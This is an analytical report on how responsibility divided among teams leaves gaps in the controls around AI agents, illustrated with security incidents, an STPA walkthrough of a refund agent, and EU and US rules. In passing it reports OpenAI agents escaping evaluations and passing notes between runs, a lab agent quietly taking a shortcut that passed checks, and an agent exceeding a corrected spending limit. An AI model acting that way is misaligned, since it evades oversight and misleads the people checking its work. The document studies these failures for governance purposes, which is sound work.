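After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Any new guard might be working with the attackers, which would give a large force a common weakness. Guards might also relax because they expected their colleagues to be watching, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who felt safer might take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

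Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the shirking argument depends on its numbers. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to nothing with six. Bunn changed only the size of that reduction, to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness. Protection then peaked at about 92% with five guards and declined slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. No public data showed which version was more accurate. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how strong they are at a real site.

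Developers, rather than the software itself, may shirk when another program also provides protection, and this need not involve laziness. Microsoft's mail developers added no check because they believed a colleague's library already made it. OpenAI's tests may also show some overcompensation. The company had a sound reason to switch off certain safeguards, but its confidence in the isolation probably made that decision easier.

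By Sagan's argument, a company should ask what people stop doing when it adds a safeguard. But none of this shows that companies should have fewer layers. Bunn points out that a rule requiring two people for a dangerous task needs enough staff, and separating approval from payment also needs more than one owner.

### Objections to seams as an explanation

Investigators found most of the facts in the comparison table by starting from the damage and working backward. The F-15 pilots didn't know many things that morning, and the helicopter schedule stands out because they then shot the helicopters down. Checking whether anyone noticed the problem beforehand partly protects against hindsight. Helicopter pilots reportedly complained about the fighters six months before the shootdown, and an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in May. Nobody is known to have warned about Microsoft's missing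 check or the link between Cloudflare's database and its proxy, so hindsight may make the seam explanation look stronger than it is in those two cases.

All six cases are also failures, so they can't show whether dividing a control between teams makes it more likely to fail. If 90% of controls depend on more than one team, about 90% of control failures will involve more than one team even if dividing the work is harmless. The CASE sample has the same problem. The Vista research largely avoids it, so it deserves more weight here than its age and subject would suggest.

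A more serious objection is that the idea fits almost any accident, because an analyst who tries hard enough can nearly always find two groups and a missing fact. The definition therefore needs to exclude some cases. A strict version would require that each layer met its own specification, that the layers had different owners, and that the failure would not have happened if those owners had agreed on how the layers fit together.

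Microsoft's missing check fits that standard best, but even that case has another possible explanation, because the documentation had assigned the check to the mail developers. The missing helicopter schedule fits well, but the F-15 pilots' failure to report their intercept doesn't. OpenAI's July repair fits in part, while the June decision to let the run continue looks like ordinary misjudgment. The Drift breach started with an intrusion into one company, but divided control helps explain how far it spread. Nobody has established who owned the relevant parts at Cloudflare or AWS. The strict definition therefore excludes some cases and leaves fewer clear examples than the table might suggest.

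Blaming gaps between teams can also excuse the managers who created them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, criticize describing OpenAI's agents as "rogue". They argue that investigating the models' behavior, instead of management's decisions and the environment the company designed, could end up supplying the company's defense. A focus on gaps between teams carries the same risk, because managers at OpenAI decided which safeguards to run and how work could restart. If investigators find that information did not pass between teams, they should ask who was responsible for making sure it did.

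Two kinds of evidence would count against the seam explanation. The first is disagreement among independent reviewers about which incident reports meet the strict definition, which would show that the concept is too vague to use. The poor agreement on the CASE paper's secondary codes is a reason to expect this problem. The second would come from comparing controls that have one owner with similar controls that have several. Microsoft's Vista records would allow a version of this comparison, using binaries of similar complexity that the same number of engineers had edited. If binaries with contributors from several organizations failed no more often than those with contributors from one, the seam explanation would lose its strongest statistical support.

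## Ways to assign responsibility for the connections between layers

A company can put one person in charge of all four layers of an agent's controls or give each layer a separate owner. A single owner can make the layers fit together, but can also make the same mistake in all of them with nobody else to catch it. Separate owners can check each other's work, but each may assume that another is doing a check that nobody does. Most practical arrangements fall between these two, and there is little evidence for any of them.

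### One owner or several

The refund that was paid twice is a good argument for a single owner. One person in charge of both the refund limit and the retry rule could have fixed the mismatch in an afternoon. After a failure, everyone would know whom to call. Microsoft's missing token check might also have been fixed sooner if one person had been responsible for the whole path from login to mailbox.

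But a department that runs all four layers will still divide the work among its staff. The AWACS crew over Iraq worked in one aircraft under one senior director, yet its two controllers failed to hand over the helicopters. Merging the layers moves the connections between them inside the department, where they are easier to repair but outsiders are less likely to notice them.

The argument for separate owners is that an owner may be unable or unwilling to see its own mistakes. Microsoft issued the keys, checked the tokens and kept the logs, but a customer noticed the intrusion. Singh points out that OpenAI both developed its models and ran the evaluations from which they escaped, and he wants outsiders to be able to examine a company's judgment that its safeguards are adequate.

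Before combining two teams' responsibilities, it helps to ask why they are separate. Separating the people who make payments from those who approve or record them guards against theft and error. But the refund limit and the retry rule for payments are separate only because the shop employs different specialists, so the policy team could take over that one retry rule without removing any check.

### Three arrangements in between

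A company can keep its separate layers and name an owner for each connection between them. The owner might come from either team, and would keep the teams' agreement up to date, test it and hear about changes on both sides. In Iyer's model, naming owners for three kinds of connection removed all five of the worst scores, though largely because of how the scoring worked. The work grows quickly, because *n* components have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four layers have six, which is manageable, but 12 components have 66. A large company would have to limit named owners to the connections where a failure could move money, delete something or expose private data.

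Another option is a central council with local leads. AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* describes a council that keeps a register of every agent, sets minimum security rules and holds a company-wide off switch. Each business unit appoints a lead, who sits on the council, sets each agent's permissions within those rules and responds first to the unit's incidents. Microsoft created a similar council for security in September 2024, made up of its deputy security chiefs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that there were 13, each responsible for a product segment such as Azure or Microsoft 365.

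Such a council brings the right people together, but it could still have overlooked the missing token check. The library and the mail system would probably have belonged to different deputies, and neither had a reason to raise a check that each believed the other was handling. Microsoft later added three more functions to the council, including one for third parties, as Technology Record's *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative* reports. The third-party function covers the connection with outside companies, which is closer to what the Drift breach called for.

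The simplest arrangement gives each agent one accountable owner, usually in the business that uses it. This prevents every team from blaming another after an incident. It works badly if the owner has no power over the layers. The manager of the refund business can't rewrite the retry rule, so making that manager accountable only decides in advance who will be blamed. The owner needs at least the power to switch the agent off and to refuse to launch it until the people responsible for each connection have shown that the connection works.

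A company could combine all three, with a council for common rules, an owner for each agent and named owners for its riskiest connections. However it assigns responsibility, these people need a regular way to find mismatches.

### Written agreements on who performs each check

Two teams can write down, for each check that passes between them, who performs it, what information it needs and what happens when it fails. A written assignment was not enough at Microsoft, where the documentation made application developers responsible for the scope check but nobody made the mail team confirm that it had accepted the job. A useful agreement would have required the mail team's signature and a test before the 2022 switch to the shared address, in which someone signed a token with a consumer key, presented it to an enterprise mailbox and confirmed that the server refused it. This would very likely have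 prevented the intrusion, even with the key stolen.

After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare began reviewing the "interface contracts" between its critical services, assuming that every connection will eventually fail. It identified two places where a better agreement could have spared nearly all its customers from the November outage. The software that read the oversized file could have fallen back on safe default values. Failing that, the proxy could have let traffic through without a proper bot score when the Bot Management module crashed.

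The two teams have to agree on whether each check should let traffic through or block it when the check fails, because letting traffic through is a sensible default for a bot score but a terrible one for a token check. Cloudflare now has product teams decide this case by case. It also requires every service to confirm that the systems it depends on are in the expected state before using their data.

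### One identifier through every layer's records

If each layer records the same identifier for a task, an investigator can link the layers' records, and the policy layer can apply rules to the whole task. The shop could give each customer's request a number that stays the same through the token, the permission check, every retry and the log. The policy layer could then limit refunds per request, and the payment service could discard duplicate refunds. A full delegation chain would also record the customer, the agent and the employee or rule that authorized the refund.

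At OpenAI, many agents used the same login for the package store. Separate credentials would have let the company see which runs were leaving notes for which others, and block them. An easier step, filing both the June alert and the July repair under the name of the evaluation, ExploitGym, might also have helped, because the leaders of the repair could then have found the message board with one search. That assumes someone wrote the June finding down, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

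An identifier helps connect records but doesn't make them easier to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. In more complicated systems, the evidence is also scattered among plans, tool calls and the agents' stored memory.

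### Joint review of changes

Some changes look local but affect what the owners of another layer can safely assume. These changes are hard to recognize, so a company needs a short list of changes that the affected owners must always discuss together, such as a new tool, a wider permission, a different retry rule or a new kind of program using an old account.

That last item might have prevented the AWS outage. When Amazon pressed its engineers to use Kiro, someone could have asked whether roles designed for people were narrow enough for an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists nearly the same hazard for AI systems: safeguards that "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level" of the model in use. A review would also have been appropriate in 1991, when a reorganization of the task force over Iraq abolished the job of coordinating two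 staffs without giving the work to anyone.

Staged releases would probably have helped Cloudflare more in November than a meeting, because a meeting would have helped only if someone there had thought of the feature file.

### Authority to stop, and evidence before a restart

Passi and Singh recommend that companies specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to repeat its work, inspect its records and challenge its output before anyone relies on it. Other people also have to recognize that authority. Even a former commander of the air component didn't know that the officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to call off an attack over Iraq.

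Several people should be able to stop an agent, but one named person should approve restarting it. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) notes that when several operators have the power to abort, any of them can act immediately without going through a chain of command, but each may also wait for another to do it. That risk is worth taking for a stop, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. A mistaken restart can do a lot of harm, so the person who approves it should preferably be someone who doesn't need the agent running to meet a target.

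That person should also ask for the cause of the failure, every earlier alert about the same agent or task, and a test showing that the repair works. At OpenAI, such a request on July 7 would probably have revealed the message board. It would not have helped on June 27, because the run never stopped.

Even stopping an agent takes some planning. If staff halt the refund agent after it calls the payment service but before the service replies, nobody knows whether the customer has the money, and someone has to check before the agent or a person tries again. Cloudflare's kill switch caused its December outage because the engineers had never used it on the kind of rule they applied it to.

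### Drills that test the layers together

Most tests cover one layer, but a drill can start with a harmless version of a bad event and follow it through every layer. Only a handful of people had been able to use Cloudflare's emergency access, and it had covered few tools. Cloudflare extended it, practiced in small teams and then ran a drill across its engineering staff on April 7, 2026. It also rehearsed with the people who write customer updates, because engineers' findings during an outage had not always reached them in a usable form.

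A Drift customer could have practiced its response to a supplier reporting stolen tokens. The exercise would have shown whether the warning would reach security or sit in a marketing inbox, who could revoke the token, and how long revoking it took. It wouldn't have stopped the August theft, which was over before the warnings arrived, but it might have led someone to ask why the token worked from any address. OpenAI would have gained more from practicing a full shutdown, because its shutdown in July began hours after the alert and missed a version of the main model.

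### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of dividing responsibility. Their teams consisted of AI agents, not departments, so the results can only suggest what might happen among people.

In the main test, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating just the 27 sickest of the 100 test patients would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In another test, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

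In each run, either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. Teams usually made less safe choices than the same model working alone. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but by only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, so a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

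The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |

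In one arrangement, the manager made one of the coders a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could edit anyone's files. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and gave it to every coder along with their part of the job. Combining the two was the most reliable. Group chats helped with some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system.

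Transcripts suggest why. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing the program and in noticing and fixing harmful results statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on that task, but only 16% on the news task, where the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

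Every agent on a team was a copy of the same model, with no budget to defend and no separate manager. A coder agent accepts a lead's edits to its file, while a platform team might not. The lead also made the program safer partly by spending more, because the task forced that choice. A company that names a safety owner for its refund agent should expect more delayed or refused refunds. Still, as in the human cases, the useful lead had both a duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it.

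### Why more reviewers are not enough

Companies often respond to a failure by adding a person to approve what the agent does. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, argue that this counts as oversight only if the person understands the agent and can see the relevant parts of its work, limit what it does and step in soon enough. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and did much less to help people understand what they were approving.

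In one case study, a biology laboratory was testing coding agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to average each fruit fly's speed with a light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error. The scientists found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked, and having more people check the final number would not have revealed it.

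In the refund case, too, a person approving the second call would have seen a broken lamp, a valid order and a request for $180, and would probably have said yes. Singh later made the same point about OpenAI, where a reviewer could understand one agent's task and still miss how a discovery in that task affected what agents did in another. Adding reviewers helps only if someone combines their findings to judge the whole system.

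The evidence here is qualitative and comes mainly from one laboratory, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of cases. Reviewers who see the same incomplete information share a weakness, so adding more of them gives little extra protection, just as adding a fifth layer with the same flaw would. Passi and Singh also warn that an overseer without time or authority becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

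### What coordination costs

Each of these remedies takes time, often from people other than those it protects. A joint review delays a product team's work to ease the security team's concerns. Staged releases slow urgent repairs as well as dangerous changes, and Cloudflare's December outage began with an urgent repair. Cloudflare says it rarely needs to change its whole network instantly, which makes the delay easier to accept there than it might be elsewhere. Cloudflare also put the recovery plan ahead of all other work for more than two quarters.

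Central teams become bottlenecks. AWS warns that when approval is slow, business units build agents without permission, and the council then knows less than it did before it required approval. AWS recommends making the approved route faster than the workaround by providing ready-made identity, logging and tools. It sells such a platform and gives no figures on how often this happens, but the warning is plausible because slow approval tempts people to bypass it.

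AWS also proposes reserving central review for agents that could affect other business units, customers or regulated work. Agents that stay within one team would need only a registration, an owner and a record of use. This would save many meetings, but it depends on putting each agent in the right category. AWS lists coding assistance among its lowest-risk uses, provided the agent can't write to shared systems. A coding agent such as Kiro could qualify, then stop qualifying a day later when an engineer lets it use a role with access to a live service. AWS says such an agent should move up a category, but this requires someone to notice that its access has changed.

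A council can also hand over control too early. AWS suggests two or more quarters without a critical incident as one sign that a business unit is ready to govern its own agents. That sign can be misleading, because the operation over Iraq also had a long safe record when the F-15s fired.

### Working the refund agent through STPA

Engineers derived System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from Leveson's theory to look for hazards before an accident. It suits the connections between layers because it doesn't start from broken parts. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop is operating properly. The steps below follow the *STPA Handbook*.

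The analysis starts with a loss, meaning anything the system's owners find unacceptable. Here, the loss is that the shop pays money it doesn't owe. The analyst then names a hazard, a state of the whole system that leads to the loss in bad enough conditions. In this case, the hazard is that the shop's refunds for an order exceed what the customer is owed. The safety constraint is the reverse, that total refunds for an order must never exceed that amount. The analyst leaves retries and tokens out of all three because naming a cause this early would narrow the search.

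The next step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. For the shop it looks like this, from top to bottom:

| Controller | Commands it sends down | Feedback it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Refund manager | Sets the refund rules | Total refunds each month |
| Policy check | Allows or refuses each call | The account and amount of that call |
| Agent and orchestrator | Send a refund | The payment service's reply, if it comes within ten seconds |
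| Payment service | Pays the customer | Confirmation from the bank |

Even this rough drawing shows that the policy check, which decides whether a payment may go ahead, receives no information about what the shop has already paid.

The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are only four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | The orchestrator's command to send a refund | The policy check's permission |
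|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | It sends nothing when the customer is owed money | It refuses a refund that the customer is owed |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | It sends a refund when the payment service has already paid | It allows a call that takes the order's total above what is owed |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | It sends a refund before anyone has confirmed the order | It allows a large refund before a person approves it |
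| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a single command | An approval for one refund stays valid for later ones |

The shop would add failing to pay a customer to its list as a separate loss. Each entry has to describe the actual situation, not the controller's information about it. "When the payment service has already paid" is correct, while "when the orchestrator treats the payment as failed" describes a possible cause and belongs in the last step.

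That step asks why an unsafe command might occur. Take the orchestrator sending a refund that the payment service has already made:

1. The orchestrator treats a late reply as a failed payment, so its picture of the situation is wrong.
2. Its retry rule, the same for every tool, tells it to send the call again.
3. The payment service can't recognize the repeat, because nobody attached a request number.
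4. The policy check allows the call, because its rule covers one call at a time.
5. The platform team is responsible for completing tasks, the policy team for limiting each call and the payments team for paying valid requests. Nobody is responsible for the total paid on an order.

The constraint in the fifth line has no owner. The *STPA Handbook* has analysts link every responsibility to the constraint it serves and then look for gaps. This constraint is a gap because no responsibility is linked to it.

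I built the flaw into this example, so finding it proves little about how well STPA finds unknown ones. STPA also covers worst cases without giving their probabilities, so the shop has to decide which unsafe commands are worth spending money to prevent. The analysis also needs an owner, because someone has to bring four teams together to draw the diagram.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show how to turn the results into rules that software outside the agent enforces. They analyzed a calendar agent that could reveal a private medical appointment while rescheduling a meeting. Their rules block some actions, require others, let safe ones proceed and send doubtful ones to a person. For the shop, software could block any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above its price, require the orchestrator to check whether a payment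 went through before it retries, let a first refund under $200 proceed and send anything larger to an employee. In a mathematical model of the calendar agent, limited to sequences of steps up to a set length, private data could leak without the rules but not with them. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software for real agents.

### A responsibility table for the refund agent

The table below assigns each of the six connections an owner from one of the two layers it joins. Security operations holds the records, so that the people who run the agent can't alter them. The refund manager is responsible for the agent as a whole but can't restart it alone.

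| What needs an owner | Owner | Who must agree | How the owner shows that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as a whole, including its launch and retirement | Refund manager | Owners of all six connections, before launch | Refunds paid match refunds owed each week |
| Identity and policy: whose request the rule tests | Identity lead | Policy lead | A token for one order can't refund another |
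| Policy and orchestration: the total paid on each order | Policy lead | Platform and payments leads | A late reply leads to one payment, not two |
| Identity and orchestration: one request number for all retries | Platform lead | Identity and payments leads | The first call and the retry carry the same number |
| Identity and logging: names in the record | Security operations lead | Identity lead | A reviewer can trace any payment to one agent and one customer |
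| Policy and logging: alerts on permitted actions | Security operations lead | Policy lead | Two refunds on one order raise an alert |
| Orchestration and logging: retries in the record | Platform lead | Security operations lead | The log marks every retry as a retry |
| Changes to tools, permissions, limits or retries | The team making the change | Owners of the connections it affects | All the tests above pass again before release |
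| Stopping the agent | Anyone on call in the four teams, or the refund manager | Nobody | The agent stops within five minutes in a drill, and staff check unfinished payments |
| Restarting the agent | Head of security | Refund manager and owners of the affected connections | A written cause, all earlier alerts about the agent and a passed test of the repair |
| Drills, twice a year | Refund manager | All four teams | A list of what failed, with a name and date for each repair |

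## What standards and laws say about divided responsibility

A shop can decide who owns each connection between its refund agent's layers, but few outside rules require it to. Most of the relevant standards and laws make someone responsible for the agent as a whole, or list each company's duties, and leave the connections to internal management or contracts. Two European laws go a little further. The AI Act requires written agreements between some companies, and a law for financial firms makes the board responsible for coordination between technical teams.

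### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's IMDA launched its framework for agents in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes one of its four parts as "making humans meaningfully accountable". Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), explains that companies should define stakeholders' responsibilities "both within the organisation and with external vendors", which covers divisions between teams as well as between companies. But the shop could follow this advice by listing its four teams and their duties, and still not notice that nobody was responsible for the total paid on an order. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

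The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues mostly asked questions, including "How do we handle delegation of authority for 'on behalf of' scenarios?" The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project was still inviting comments in mid-November, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity center, NCCoE. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI.) NIST plans to demonstrate the technology but has not issued final guidance.

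NIST uses "accountability" here mainly to mean being able to tell who acted. Like the February draft, NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* says each agent's identity should be tied to the user or system that operates it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents using people's logins create an "accountability vacuum". Separate identities for agents would fix that problem, but the shop's policy and platform teams could still disagree about whose job it was to prevent the second payment.

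Booth and colleagues also limit their project to agents inside a business and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. That limit is understandable for a first project, but it leaves out the cases where responsibility is hardest to assign. NIST acknowledges in its August post that a company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

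In September, NIST published final guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). They give both government agencies and their cloud suppliers recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Dividing the work between customer and supplier would not by itself have prevented the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, because the missing check fell between two teams at the supplier.

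### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but most of its relevant duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent or a coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed them. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The table uses the December 2027 date.

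| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, record-keeping | Provider | A system that records events automatically | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 25, value chain | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on information and technical access | December 2, 2027 |
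| Article 26, use | Deployer | Capable overseers, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If a company buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes that company the provider of a high-risk system, with all of that provider's duties.

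Article 25 comes closest to a rule about connections. It requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" so that the provider can meet its own legal duties. It does not require them to record who performs each check or to test that their parts work together. It also exempts most suppliers of free, open-source tools, and it does not cover an agreement between a deployer and the maker of a tool that the deployer connects later.

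The rules on logs leave a similar gap. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs a system generates "to the extent such logs are under their control". Neither has to use an identifier that the other would recognize, so an investigator could obtain both sets and still be unable to match them.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". But it preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", so the deployer decides how to divide the work among its teams. The Act regulates the provider's internal organisation more closely, with Article 17 requiring "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". A provider could meet that requirement with either a good table of connections and their owners or an ordinary list of departments.

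### A financial firm's board under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers a firm's computer systems in general, which would include an agent that handles payments. Article 5 requires the management body, normally the board, to "bear the ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's technology risk. Regulators can penalize individual board members if national law allows it.

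The same article requires the board to set clear roles for every technology function and to ensure "effective and timely communication, cooperation and coordination among those functions". Of these laws, this one comes closest to making someone responsible for the connections between teams inside a firm. If the shop were a bank, its board would have to explain to a regulator how the policy team was supposed to learn about the retry rule, and showing that each team had followed its own specification would not be enough.

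Directors will not read retry rules themselves, but DORA gives them a reason to make sure that someone does. It leaves them to decide who. Most firms cannot use the simplest solution, a single owner for everything, because Article 6 requires them to keep their risk management, control and internal audit functions independent of each other.

Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that uses a supplier's technology remains "fully responsible" for meeting its own obligations. DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated the first group of these suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

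### Agents that act across organizations

The report that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government makes no policy recommendations. For each failure it examines, it identifies who is in a position to act, and the answer depends on which of three tiers the agents are in:

- Under *singular governance*, one organization governs every agent and can change any of them.
- Under *federated governance*, several organizations use agents under agreed rules, as sellers might in an online marketplace. Each controls its own agents, and the marketplace controls what passes between them.
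- In *open environments*, no shared rules bind the agents, so each organization has to treat a stranger's agent as possibly hostile.

Reid and colleagues count a division or even a single team as an organization if it has its own authority. By that standard, a company whose four layers belong to four teams may be closer to a federation than it appears on its organization chart. It may need what separate companies need, such as a shared vocabulary, joint tests and an agreed way to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues warn that two sides can use a word like "authorised" with different meanings.

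Limiting each agent's permissions to its role, separating duties among agents, keeping an audit trail and investigating suppliers are all practices that carry over well from human organizations. An identifiable party should answer for each agent, including the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it, just as managers answer for their staff.

Other practices depend on assumptions that hold for people but not for agents. A failure can spread through a group of agents before a person can step in. Many agents may be copies of one design, so they can all make the same mistake at once, which is less likely among people who think independently. Agents' messages to each other may also become unreadable to the people supervising them. Finally, an agent does not fear dismissal or a lawsuit. This difference matters most for the law, because a penalty can deter only the people and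 companies behind the agent.

Reid and colleagues give an example of this going wrong between two companies. A buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realizes it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above $10,000. The fault lies in the buyer's systems, but the seller may already have begun to act on the deal. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have made it easier to undo.

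Even working out what happened can be difficult, because each company records only what happens in its own systems. The proposed remedy is a shared identity system and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A company can't later disown a record it has signed, though the signature doesn't prove that the record is true. Products from different vendors may not support the same identity standards, and no institution is clearly responsible for making them compatible.

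The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely designed agents to work together, and none had yet deliberately connected agents across several business functions. The analysis of the second and third tiers therefore relies more on reasoning, experiments and comparisons with other markets than on experience.

### Who has to report an incident

After an incident, the developer, a supplier and the victim may each hold part of the evidence. The rules differ on who must report it:

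| Rules | Who reports | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority, normally within 15 days | The deployer tells the provider first, then the authority |
| AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | No matching duty for victims |
| DORA | The financial firm, to its regulator | The supplier must help, under its contract |
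| US practices for training and testing agents | Nobody has to | Nothing |

The first of these duties, to report incidents, formally began on August 2, 2026, but it probably has nothing to cover until December 2027. The Omnibus kept the Act's general start date, as ComplexDiscovery notes, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the postponed sections include the one that defines high-risk systems. The duty for model developers has applied since August 2025.

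A rule that relies on one company to report an incident works badly if that company doesn't know about it, as OpenAI at first did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the AI Act's rule for model developers covers a model still in testing. Even if it does, it would have required nothing of OpenAI until OpenAI knew about the break-in, and it would not have required Hugging Face to send its evidence to anyone. DORA handles divided evidence better because it requires the supplier's contract to include help with incidents, so the supplier has agreed to help before one occurs. Reid and colleagues go further and propose that everyone who shares a platform report incidents to each other.

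In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and checking containment before agents resume work. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in one respect, since a victim can't insist on a voluntary practice. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so it excludes cases where an attacker has hijacked the agent. A hijacked agent could do the victim the same damage, and at first nobody may know whether an attacker is involved.

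### One responsible party, or whoever controlled the layer

None of these rules settles who pays when a connection fails. The law could hold one party responsible, most obviously the company that deployed the agent, or it could make each company pay for failures in the layer it controlled.

Suppose the shop's agent charged a customer $180 twice instead of paying a refund twice, and that a different supplier ran each layer. If the law makes the shop liable, the shop repays the customer, who doesn't need to know anything about retries. If liability follows the layer, the customer has to find out which one failed, using records that the shop and its suppliers hold. It may turn out that every layer met its specification, so none failed and the customer would get nothing. This is a serious weakness of liability by layer, which would also encourage suppliers to promise as little as possible in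 their specifications.

Reid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, which they call diffuse causation. Sometimes harm results from many individually reasonable actions, so even a perfect record contains no decisive step. They suggest attaching accountability to roles a company assigns in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterward.

The argument for liability by layer is that it puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem. Drift's customers had little way to check how Salesloft stored their tokens, and making each customer solely responsible would have given Salesloft less reason to protect those tokens. The customers could try to recover their losses from Salesloft, but a small company that accepts a large supplier's standard contract may have few rights to do so.

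SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) points out that cloud companies already divide security duties by layer. Its analysts, Dave Vellante and Krista Case, think agents need an arrangement that also defines who can stop an action, who can prove what happened and "who pays when it goes wrong". Each of these could easily be a different company. The one that pays should at least have a right to the evidence, or it can't recover anything from the others.

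The two approaches work better together. One party can compensate the victim and then recover money from the companies whose layers contributed to the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does something like this for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and if several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, which comes close to recognizing a seam between products. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a double charge or a company's business losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

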